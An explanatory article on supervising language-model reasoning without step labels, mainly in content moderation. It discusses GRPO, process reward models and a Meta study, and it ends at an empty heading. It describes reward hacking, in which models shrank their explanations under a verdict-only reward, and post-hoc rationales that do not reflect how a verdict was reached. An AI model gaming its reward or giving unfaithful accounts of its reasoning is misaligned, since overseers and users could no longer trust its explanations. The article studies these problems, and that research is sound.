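# Checking reasoning steps without step labels in content moderation and other non-mathematical domains

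## What it means to supervise reasoning when only the verdict is labelled

Content moderation means deciding whether posts, images and messages break a platform's rules. Human reviewers and automated classifiers have done most of this work so far, but platforms have begun to give some of it to large language models because they can read the written rules alongside the post. Many of these models write out their reasoning before giving a decision. Language models often do the same when they weigh medical evidence or apply legal rules to facts.

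Developers train and test content moderation models mostly on decisions. A reviewer has labelled each post "keep" or "remove", but nobody has labelled the steps of reasoning that a model later writes about it. Labelling them would take experts a long time, and no calculator or compiler can do it for them. Researchers have therefore proposed several ways to tell good reasoning from bad without step labels. These methods differ in what they count as a good step, so the same reasoning can pass one check and fail another.

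### The task and a constructed case

A moderation model takes an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and produces a *trace* (the reasoning it writes out) and a *verdict* (the final decision). Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, use this format at Meta and attach a probability to the verdict. A trace divides into *steps*, usually a sentence or a line each. A *step label*, made by a person or a model, records whether one step is good.

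In this invented example, the policy's only rule is that moderators remove posts that insult people for their religion, unless the post quotes such an insult to condemn it. A post reads: "A man on my bus shouted 'people of your religion are vermin' at a woman today. Nobody should have to hear that." The author quotes the insult and condemns it, so the right verdict is "keep".

Trace A applies the exception soundly:

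- A1. The post contains an insult to people for their religion.
- A2. The author is quoting someone else.
- A3. The author condemns the insult.
- A4. The rule allows quotation for that purpose, so the verdict is "keep".

Trace B arrives at the same verdict through a false statement:

- B1. The post contains the insult "vermin".
- B2. The insult is not about religion.
- B3. The rule covers only insults about religion, so the verdict is "keep".

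In both cases the model relies on what it has written, so the verdict would have changed if A3 or B2 had come out the other way. Trace C has the same words as trace A, but it comes from a model that would output "keep" for this post regardless of the steps. Trace C is a *post-hoc rationale*, reasoning written to fit a verdict that the model reached in some other way.

A developer who looks only at the verdict would count all three traces as correct, but their reasoning would lead to different verdicts on other posts. Suppose the man on the bus posts the same sentence in his own voice. The reasoning in trace A leads to removal. The mistake in trace B, if repeated, leaves the insult online. Trace C doesn't show what its model would do, because the steps played no part in the first decision.

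Users also have a stake in the reasons. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions from outside the company. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, published on 1 October 2026, lists better explanations to users among the possible benefits of these models. The Board also asks for public comment on appeals, on preventing hallucinated (invented) outputs, and on ways to test and audit the systems. A few months earlier, it had found that users often do not learn which rule they broke or why they were penalised, according to LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process*. An explanation taken from trace B would give a user a rule and a false reason, so someone who had reported the post could not appeal sensibly.

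Some moderation models produce no reasoning steps to check. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes a small classifier that returns one probability for each category of a policy and generates no text. The model in Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* reads a policy and a post and outputs a single character, 0 or 1. This design is faster and cheaper to run. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a model that offers both options, with a fast mode that only classifies and a slower mode that writes a reasoning trace, which NVIDIA recommends for complex or unfamiliar policies. If a model gives only a probability, a developer can test its verdicts and how they change from post to post, but the other checks discussed here don't apply.

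### Outcome supervision and process supervision

*Outcome supervision* means training or scoring a model by its verdict alone, while *process supervision* uses the quality of its reasoning steps. Either can use a reward model, which is a second model trained to produce the scores. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a whole response, normally an estimate of the chance that the final answer is right. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step.

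An ORM trained on verdict labels receives the target "correct" for both trace A and trace B. A good PRM might give each step of trace A a 0.95 probability of being correct, and the steps of trace B probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95. Multiplying the step scores, a common way to score a whole trace, gives about 0.81 for trace A and 0.09 for trace B.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared supervising final answers with supervising reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for models supervised by final answers and 22.3% for models that imitated human-written solutions. The reasoning differed much more. When the final answer was correct, human raters found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of cases for the best model that learned directly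 from final answers, without human-written solutions, and in 3.8% for the best process-based method.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a harder set of problems, MATH, and a stronger model. They paid people to mark each step of the model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers then used a PRM trained on these labels to pick one solution from many attempts at each test problem. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems and did better than either an ORM or a majority vote. The PRM and ORM had been trained on different data, which weakens the comparison between them, so the researchers repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and process supervision again did better.

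These results are the main reason to want step-level scores in other domains, but they also show how much human labelling such scores can require. PRM800K took 800,000 human judgments, in a subject where a program can check the final answer to most problems.

### How training on verdicts treats the steps

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. A *rollout* is one sampled completion, starting either from the prompt or from a partly written trace. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Liu and colleagues, among others, have since applied to moderation.

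GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. If rollout *i* earns reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The group average does the work that older algorithms give to a separate network trained to predict rewards. Leaving that network out saves memory, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains.

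Suppose a model produces four rollouts for the post about the bus, and the reward is 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove".

| Rollout | Reasoning | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trace A | keep | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Trace B | keep | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Finds the religious insult, then overlooks the exception | remove | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Repeats A1 to A3, then wrongly concludes that quoted insults break the rule | remove | 0 | −1 |

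The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are plus or minus 1. In this form of GRPO, every step of a trace gets the same advantage, a limitation that motivates *VeriGate* (2026). Training therefore reinforces the false statement B2 as strongly as the sound application of the exception in A4. It also discourages the first three steps of rollout 4, even though they are correct.

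Some of this evens out over a large training set. A model that classifies religious insults as unrelated to religion will lose reward on posts that should be removed only because of such an insult. The correction depends on the data containing enough of these posts, and on the model making the same mistake on them.

Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward contribute nothing, since no rollout differs from the average. For that reason *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which applies GRPO to moderation, keeps only cases where some sampled predictions are right and some are wrong. If a model answers "keep" four times out of four, each time through the mistake in trace B, the verdict reward does nothing to correct the mistake. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives the rare rollout in a lopsided group a larger advantage. With one correct rollout out of four, the correct one gets an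 advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division for this reason, at the risk of learning less from hard cases that the model rarely gets right.

GRPO can use step scores where they exist. In the process version in *DeepSeekMath*, a PRM scores every step, the algorithm normalises the scores across all steps in the group, and each step's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that step to the end. Suppose a perfect scorer gives 1 to every sound step and 0 to the first mistake and everything after it, the convention that Uesato and colleagues used for their labels. The four rollouts have thirteen steps between them, nine scored 1 and four scored 0. After normalisation, a sound step scores about +0.67 and an unsound one −1.5. The false step B2 gets an advantage of −3, instead of the +1 it got from the verdict reward, and the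 first step of rollout 4 rises from −1 to +0.5. However, the error after A2 and A3 in rollout 4 still lowers their advantages to about −0.17 and −0.83, although both steps are correct. On two mathematics benchmarks, the process version did better than the version with one reward per answer.

### Why a moderation step is hard to test

Mathematics offers more ways to obtain step scores like the thirteen in that example. A solution in *Let's Verify Step by Step* moves from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14. Anyone can confirm this step by multiplying out the bracket, and so can algebra software. Similarly, a developer can check a program by compiling it and running it on test inputs.

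Checking reasoning steps can require human judgement in mathematics too. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues all used human labellers because they had no reliable program for checking steps written in ordinary language. The labellers sometimes disagreed, even about grade-school arithmetic. For the model with the lowest final-answer error in Uesato and colleagues' comparison, 0.0% of correct answers had faulty reasoning if both raters had to see the fault, and 6.8% did if one was enough. Still, two people who disagree about a line of arithmetic can redo the calculation.

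Two people who disagree about A3 have no such procedure. In the constructed case the condemnation is plain, but if the post had ended "Nobody should have to hear that on a bus," the author might be objecting to the insult or only to the place where the man shouted it. The rule doesn't cover this, and careful reviewers might split. They might also disagree about whether a remark about a religious institution insults its members, or whether someone who quotes a statement sarcastically is condemning it. Liu and colleagues describe this difficulty when they observe that moderation has no "safety compiler". The verdict labels have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A GSM8K answer is a whole number that a program can match exactly, while a "keep" label depends on how a reviewer read the policy.

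### Three meanings of "without step labels"

Papers that claim to assess reasoning without step labels differ in what they give up. This matters because each approach makes the developer rely on some other source of judgment.

**Labels made by a model.** Step labels can come from a *judge model*, a language model asked to grade another model's output. It reads the trace and marks each step, often against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Lightman and colleagues did something close to this in their smaller experiments, where their large PRM supplied the labels for training small ones. Those labels still depended indirectly on human judgment, since the large PRM had learned from PRM800K. A general-purpose judge that has never seen marked moderation traces lacks that indirect human guidance, and if it misreads the policy, its labels will repeat the error.

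**Labels inferred from verdicts.** The developer uses verdict labels to infer labels for the steps. One method samples many rollouts from a partly written trace and counts how many end in the right verdict. Lambert still classes a model trained on such counts as a PRM, if the training uses a separate label for each step. A model can also pick up information about steps without being given step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM on final answers alone and found that its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. They called this somewhat surprising and warned that it might be peculiar to their dataset. A wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer in grade-school arithmetic, but a moderation trace can contain a wrong step and still reach the right verdict, as in trace B.

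When there are no labels of any kind, the developer has the model's traces and verdicts but no record of which verdicts are right. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey rewards based on a model's own certainty or on agreement between its repeated samples. They caution that these rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors, and to exploitation during training, as they depend less on independent evidence. The rewards require few resources and can be applied to any post, but if four rollouts all contain the error B2, they agree perfectly and a reward for agreement does not penalise it.

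### Four questions about a step

A judge or labeller who marks a step "good" may be answering any of several questions. Mathematical work has often combined two of them, whether the step is correct and whether it leads towards the right answer. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step that either stated something incorrect or made the right answer unreachable unless the solver undid it. The neutral label in PRM800K included steps that were valid but poor suggestions. Lambert, by contrast, stresses that PRM labels concern whether a step is correct, not whether the solution is on the right path. In moderation these questions can have opposite answers for the same step, so it helps to ask them separately.

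In practice, a checker can assess whether a step is true only by checking whether the post, the policy or other supplied evidence supports it. This property is called *grounding*. B2 lacks it because the quoted sentence explicitly names religion.

Step B2 helps the model reach the right verdict, "keep", because that verdict is almost certain once the model has written that the insult is not about religion. Step A1 is true but may well make the right verdict less likely, since a model that has just identified a religious insult is closer to removing the post until it considers the exception.

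A verdict *causally depends* on a step if removing or altering the step would change the verdict. This dependence is a fact about the model that produced the trace, and a reader cannot determine it from the text.

A verdict has *derivability* if it follows from the written rules and the facts of the case alone. Suppose a trace includes the claim that a post does little harm because it has only nine readers. The claim may be true, it supports the right verdict, and the model may have relied on it. But the policy has no exception for small audiences, so the rules don't permit this step.

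| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the steps true? | Yes | B2 is false | Yes |
| Do they help reach "keep"? | Yes, taken together | Yes | No, the verdict is already fixed |
| Does the verdict depend on them? | Yes | Yes, on B2 | No |
| Do the rules permit the reasoning? | Yes | Only if B2 were true | Yes, as written |

A check on truth or on the rules can catch trace B if the checker reads the post correctly. Neither check can distinguish trace C from trace A, because their texts are identical. To tell them apart, a developer has to experiment on the model, for instance by changing A3 and seeing whether the verdict changes.

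## Why a correct verdict does not show sound reasoning

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that Meta had trained moderation models by reinforcement learning on data from its own products. The models learned from a few hundred labelled examples, but rewarding correct verdicts led them to write almost no reasoning. The researchers then tried to improve the reasoning without step labels.

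### Meta's three tasks

The study covers three tasks, called Task1, Task2 and Task3, in which a model decides whether content violates a policy. A prompt can include the content, the account's name, biography and follower count, and a list of policies to apply in order. The model writes its reasoning, then fills in a short form with an answer for each policy and a final decision. The researchers used GRPO to train two small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, and Qwen3 8B.

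Expert labels are expensive even when they record only a verdict, which gave Meta a practical reason to try this. Policy writers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, and training expert reviewers to apply it takes a couple of months. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, which often need several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

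Reinforcement learning needed fewer verdict labels than *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given outputs. With a few hundred examples, it often matched or beat SFT with tens of thousands. When the researchers first fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples and then added reinforcement learning, recall at 90% precision rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. This measure is the share of violating posts a model catches when its threshold is set so that 90% of the posts it flags are real violations.

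The only automatic check available to Meta compared the final true or false with the label, so it left the reasoning steps unchecked. Liu and colleagues say moderation lacks a "safety compiler". A code compiler gives the same answer every time and usually points to the faulty line. A safety compiler would have to be as consistent about a reasoning trace and usually point to the faulty step.

### What the verdict reward did to the explanations

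Under that reward, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 during training. Many became a brief or empty phrase followed by "True" or "False". Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. That description fits only if the reward was meant to encourage reasoning, because it still measured correct verdicts as designed.

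The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, along with a separate hallucination detector, to count errors in the traces. They distinguish failures to follow the instructions from factual errors, which are claims not grounded in the policy or evidence. The measured rate of factual errors fell during training, but the researchers attribute most of the fall to the traces getting shorter and so containing fewer statements that could be wrong.

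If each factual statement has a 5% chance of being wrong, a trace with ten statements has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and a trace with two has about a 10% chance. The model is no more reliable when it writes the shorter trace. Counting errors per statement would remove this distortion, although a model could still improve its rate by making only safe statements. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a similar incentive in training that rewards grounding directly. The reward penalized unsupported sentences but not missing content, and one model's responses shortened sharply within a few training steps.

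Reward hacking may not fully explain Meta's short traces, because the formula that turns rewards into updates can also lead to shorter responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each word of a short correct answer is reinforced more strongly than each word of a long one. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B twice, changing only the formula. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, a variant that works with whole responses instead of single tokens. Meta's researchers borrowed their normalisation from GSPO to reduce length bias, but they may have introduced some of the bias they were trying to avoid. The training data also affected length, as responses under GSPO stopped shrinking when Liu, Yin and colleagues added mathematics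 problems that needed longer reasoning.

Sometimes a model gains little from writing out its reasoning. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models to pick an answer after reading several candidate solutions. Their reasoning soon shrank to repeating the template in the instructions, and a version trained to answer directly did only slightly worse.

### Starting with or without demonstrations

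Liu and colleagues compared two starting points for reinforcement learning. Models that began reinforcement learning directly followed instructions poorly, and their traces went off topic or broke the required structure. Models that first imitated demonstrations kept a stable structure but made more factual errors. Their traces were plausible but justified the right label with claims that the policy or content did not support.

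Trace B is an error of this second kind. A check on format would pass it, although B2 is false.

The researchers describe such traces as post-hoc rationales, but their measurements don't establish that. A model can rely on a false step to reach its verdict, and the researchers report no experiment that altered the steps to see whether the verdict changed.

### A reward in four parts

To get longer and better-grounded traces, Liu and colleagues combined four rewards, each with a weight of one quarter:

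$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{acc}} + \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{fmt}} + \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{len}} + \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{rub}}$$

The accuracy reward compares the verdict with the label. The format reward requires a trace and an answer in the expected layout, and the length reward favours responses within a target range. The rubric reward uses a judge model or human annotations to assess whether the reasoning follows the instructions and applies the policy correctly. In a profile-matching task, for example, the judge checks whether the trace compares the two profile images properly.

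The rubric may contain several questions about particular steps, but it produces a single number for the whole response. Suppose all four rollouts for the post about the bus get full marks for format and length, and the judge gives 1 to a fully sound trace and 0 to any other. Trace A then scores 1, trace B scores 0.75, and the two rollouts that end in "remove" score 0.5 each. The GRPO advantages are about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Training still reinforces trace B, though less than the +1 it received from the verdict reward, and the false step B2 gets the same +0.30 as the true step B1. Training still penalises the correct steps in rollout 4.

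The rubric helps more when the verdicts agree. If one rollout gives trace A and three give trace B, the model learns nothing from a verdict reward. With the rubric, trace A gets about +1.73 and each copy of trace B about −0.58. This works only if the judge detects that B2 is false; otherwise, all four rollouts get the same score.

Meta tested the combinations on Task1. The scores are precision (the share of flagged posts that are violations), recall (the share of violations that the model flags) and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are high. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

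| Model | Rewards | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, format | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, format, length | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| Qwen3 8B | All four | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy, format | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy, format, length | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
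| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All four | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The rubric raised F1 by 0.12 for one model and 0.06 for the other. The length reward helped only the second. All the F1 intervals within each model overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the improvement could still be real, and both models moved in the same direction. On Task3, where human annotations could verify the rubric's labels, the area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC) was 4% higher than with accuracy and format alone. PRAUC summarises performance across all thresholds.

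Both results concern verdicts, but Liu and colleagues also report that the rubric score kept rising after the accuracy reward levelled off, and that the reasoning became more detailed. However, the rubric score was part of what training maximised, so its rise is weak evidence of better grounding. An independent judge's count of unsupported claims before and after the rubric was added would have been more informative.

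### Why verdict probabilities become extreme

A moderation team usually wants a probability as well as a verdict, so that it can set its own threshold or send doubtful posts to a person. Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning models mostly gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. This happens because the trace usually contains the conclusion before the model gives its verdict. After a line such as A4, "so the verdict is 'keep'", the model gives "keep" a probability close to 1, however doubtful the case was. The team gets the probability of the verdict given that particular trace, but it needs the probability given the post alone.

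Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect *implicit answer conditioning* in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They tested it on models that answer questions about images, measuring how well a model's confidence ranked its correct answers above its incorrect ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With reasoning, confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, and on one set of questions the score fell from 0.498 to 0.141. When they masked every mention of the answer in the trace, the score recovered to 0.475. Masking the same number of randomly chosen tokens raised it only to 0.210.

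Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that judge models that reason before scoring spread their probability over a narrower range of scores, which often makes them less accurate. This narrowing also complicates any measure that treats a settled verdict as a sign of good reasoning, such as the conditional decision entropy that Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) use for hateful memes in *ExPO-HM*.

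Meta's first remedy was to sample several traces *r* for the same prompt *q* and average the resulting probabilities of a verdict *y*:

$$P(y \mid q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y \mid r_i, q)$$

Suppose three traces for the bus post give "remove" a probability of 0.01 and a fourth, which overlooks the exception, gives it 0.99. The average is about 0.26, from which the team can tell that the model could reach either verdict. On Task2, averaging four traces improved recall at 90% precision by 0.05 over a single trace generated without random sampling. However, a single randomly sampled trace already gained 0.03, and averaging eight gained no more than that, so the benefit of averaging looks small. Like other measures of agreement, averaging also can't reveal a mistake that every trace shares.

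In the second remedy, the model reasons, gives a first verdict, answers some narrower questions about the evidence (such as whether the content contains a link), and then gives a final verdict. Scoring the final verdict raised PRAUC on Task3 from 0.77 to 0.89 and recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59, a far larger gain than averaging produced on Task2. This gain may not carry over to other settings, since Welch and colleagues saw extreme overconfidence when models repeatedly reasoned and answered in one conversation. With either remedy, better probabilities help a team decide which verdicts to trust, but they do not show whether the steps behind those verdicts are true.

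### Agreement between verdicts

On Task2, Liu and colleagues counted how often at least half of a model's sampled verdicts were correct. With one sample, the figure was 0.72 after fine-tuning alone and 0.82 after reinforcement learning. With 32 samples, it was 0.77 and 0.83. They suggest that reinforcement learning mostly made the model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. If so, the gain in accuracy needn't reflect any new ability to reason about policy.

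The researchers also used agreement to choose training data. In *disagreement filtering*, a model produces six traces for each labelled post. A post is "easy" if all six verdicts are right and "hard" if all are wrong, and the rest are disagreements. Training Qwen3 8B on 61 disagreements from Task1 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 posts and 0.79 for the easy ones alone. Meta bases its claim that reinforcement learning can need a hundred times fewer labels than fine-tuning on this result and the earlier savings.

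The result is promising, but the reporting has gaps. The three groups add up to 703 posts, more than the stated total. The study says that removing hard posts consistently improves performance, but the score was 0.87 with the full set and 0.86 without the hard posts. The study also doesn't explain why the same model scores 0.87 on Task1 here but at most 0.61 in the reward comparison.

The filter can also remove posts whose traces contain mistakes that a rubric could have caught. If all six traces for the bus post contain B2, the post counts as easy, so the model never trains on it.

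### From accuracy to sound reasoning

It is tempting to reason that a model which is usually right must be reasoning well. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The model's verdicts match the labels on most posts it has not seen before.
2. A verdict that matches its label is right.
3. The model reaches its verdicts by following the steps in its traces.
4. Unsound steps would usually lead to wrong verdicts.

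If all four conditions hold, most of the model's traces are sound. A developer can test the first condition directly. With the four-part reward, Qwen3 8B had a precision of 0.54 on Task1, so nearly half the posts it flagged were not violations, and the first condition fails. The filtered model did much better.

The second premise depends on the labels. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. A label in such a case may record only which moderator acted last. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) adds that scoring decisions by their agreement with human labels can penalise those that the policy supports.

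Trace C is a counterexample to the third premise because its steps did not affect the verdict. A long record of correct verdicts from such a model is a reason to trust its verdicts on similar posts, but not to believe its explanations.

Training a model with a reward for correct answers can make its answers depend less on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning traces short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. Dependence on the trace fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. Accuracy could still improve. Where the traces had become both unimportant to the answer and uninformative, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well.

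In that experiment, imitating 64 demonstration traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning substantially raised dependence on eight tasks where it had been close to zero. Meta found that models which began with demonstrations made more factual errors. The two findings are compatible because Yu and colleagues measured whether the model used its trace, while Meta measured whether the trace was true, and a model can rely heavily on a false step, as it does in trace B.

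Trace B breaks the fourth premise. Suppose a model works from the false assumption that comparing people to animals is never an insult about religion. A test set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rule, five of them only because of an animal comparison. Another 15 posts quote such a comparison to condemn it. If the model handles everything else correctly, it gets five posts wrong and has an accuracy of 99.5% and an F1 of about 0.97. On the 20 posts where the assumption matters, it gives a false reason every time but reaches the correct verdict on 15. The model will make many more mistakes if abusive animal comparisons become more common, for example in a wave of abuse that uses the word "vermin".

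Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, defend a weaker version of this premise. They assume only that sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. Let these two rates be α and β, and let *p* be the share of traces that are sound. For a large group of rollouts, with σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected GRPO advantages are

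$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Whenever α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training on answers alone should make sound reasoning more common. The researchers support this with results from mathematics benchmarks, where a judge model checked the reasoning traces. A model trained on answers produced solutions with both a correct answer and sound reasoning more often than its counterpart without this training, however many attempts each had.

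The theorem is about averages, which can hide differences between individual traces, as in the bus post example. Of the four rollouts under the verdict reward, only trace A is sound, so *p* is 1/4 and α is 1. One of the three unsound traces reaches "keep", so β is 1/3. With σ at 0.5, the formulas give +1 for sound traces and −1/3 for unsound ones, as the theorem predicts. But that −1/3 is the average of +1 for trace B and −1 for each of the other two. Training therefore discourages unsound reasoning on average but still rewards trace B, which reaches the right verdict through unsound reasoning.

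Having only two possible verdicts also weakens the general pressure toward sound reasoning. In a mathematics problem with many possible answers, a flawed solution rarely reaches the right one, but in moderation even a guess can be right half the time. Suppose half the traces are sound, and sound traces reach the correct answer with probability α = 0.95. If flawed traces do so with probability β = 0.05, the average advantages are 0.9 for sound traces and −0.9 for flawed ones. If β rises to 0.6, these shrink to about 0.42 and −0.42.

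Even in mathematics, correct answers often come with bad reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 correct answers to olympiad-style problems. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a judge model found flaws in 26% of correct responses from a mathematics model. *FAPO* (2025) reports flaws in 20% to 40% of correct responses across several models. That share fell during training, as Wen and colleagues predicted, but some flawed solutions persisted throughout. These studies used different problems and standards for a flaw, so their figures are not directly comparable. Outside mathematics, *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports that, on a test set chosen for its difficult cases, 49.5% of traces with at least one ungrounded step still reached the correct answer.

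## Inferring step scores from verdict labels

A developer with plenty of verdict labels and no step labels can try to infer step scores from the verdicts. If a verdict is right, some of the steps presumably contributed to it, and if it is wrong, at least one step is probably at fault. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment* and have developed most of their solutions on mathematics. Nearly all of these solutions have trouble with Trace B, which has a false step but a correct verdict.

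### Counting the rollouts that end well

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a model called the completer takes the problem and the solution up to that step, and writes *N* different endings. Let $c_j$ be 1 if rollout *j* ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The step then gets one of two scores:

$$\text{soft} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j, \qquad \text{hard} = \max(c_1, \dots, c_N)$$

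The soft score is the share of rollouts that succeed. The hard score is 1 if any of them does.

Suppose the completer writes eight rollouts from B2, the false claim that the insult is not about religion. Five continue to B3 and end in "keep". One corrects B2, applies the exception for quotation and also ends in "keep". The last two correct B2 but omit the exception, so they end in "remove". Six of the eight verdicts are right, which gives B2 a soft score of 0.75 and a hard score of 1. Only one of those six rollouts is soundly reasoned, and the two that lower the score both correct the false claim.

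To build the training data, the researchers sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models and ran eight rollouts from every step. This gave them about 170,000 scored solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained a PRM on the hard scores and used it to pick one solution out of 256 for each problem. With solutions from DeepSeek-67B, it picked a correct one for 47.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for a majority vote. Using the PRM as the reward in reinforcement learning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while using an ORM raised it to 31.3%. These results show that the scores help a model find correct answers, but not whether the PRM can recognise a wrong step.

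### Why two possible verdicts make luck common

Suppose a step is so unhelpful that the completer can only guess among *k* equally likely answers. The soft score then averages 1/*k*. The hard score is 1 if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, which happens with probability $1-(1-1/k)^8$.

| Possible answers | Average soft score | Chance of a hard score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 99.6% |
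| 10 | 0.10 | 57.0% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 7.7% |

A useless step almost always gets a hard score of 1 in moderation, whereas it usually gets 0 in a mathematics problem with a hundred plausible answers. The soft score is more informative, but it also depends on the completer's general tendency to keep or remove posts. If the completer keeps 90% of posts whatever the reasoning, every step about a harmless post scores around 0.9.

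A false step can score higher than a useless one if it points towards the right verdict, as B2 does. The same step scores badly on posts where it points towards the wrong verdict. If the man on the bus posts the insult in his own voice, the right verdict is "remove". The five rollouts that follow B2 then fail and the three that correct it succeed, so its soft score falls to 0.375.

A PRM trained on both posts therefore has to give the same false sentence a high score in one post and a low score in the other. It could do this without checking the sentence, by predicting the right verdict for each post and giving high scores to steps that support that verdict, in which case it would repeat the verdict label at every step.

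### Subtracting the previous step's value

A soft score says how promising the trace is after a step, so a step can score well because of what came before it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define a step's reward as the change in value instead:

$$r_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$$

Here $q_t$ is the value after step *t*. The table applies this to traces A and B, with invented rollout counts.

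| Text so far | Rollouts ending in "keep" | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 4 of 8 | 0.500 | |
| A1 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| A1 to A2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | +0.250 |
| A1 to A3 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.250 |
| A1 to A4 | 8 of 8 | 1.000 | +0.125 |
| B1 | 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 0 |
| B1 to B2 | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | +0.250 |
| B1 to B3 | 8 of 8 | 1.000 | +0.250 |

Subtracting the value before a step from the value after it removes credit the step inherited from earlier steps. If the model added "The post mentions a bus" after A3, the value would stay at 0.875 and the new sentence would score 0. The completer's leniency also cancels out, because it raises the values before and after the step alike.

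But B2 still gets +0.25, as much as the true steps A2 and A3, because it does make the right verdict more likely. A1 loses its credit for correctly identifying a religious insult. The changes in each trace also add up to its final value minus its starting value, so traces A and B both total 0.5. Subtracting one estimate from another adds noise too. With eight independent rollouts at each point, the standard error of B2's change is about 0.23, nearly as large as the change.

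The model that produced trace C outputs "keep" regardless of its steps. Every value is 1, so subtraction gives a change of 0 at every step, which suggests that the verdict was settled before the first step. This inference requires rollouts from the same model that produced the trace, and *Math-Shepherd* used a separate completer. A direct test would alter a step and see whether the verdict changes.

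### Picking right answers and finding wrong steps

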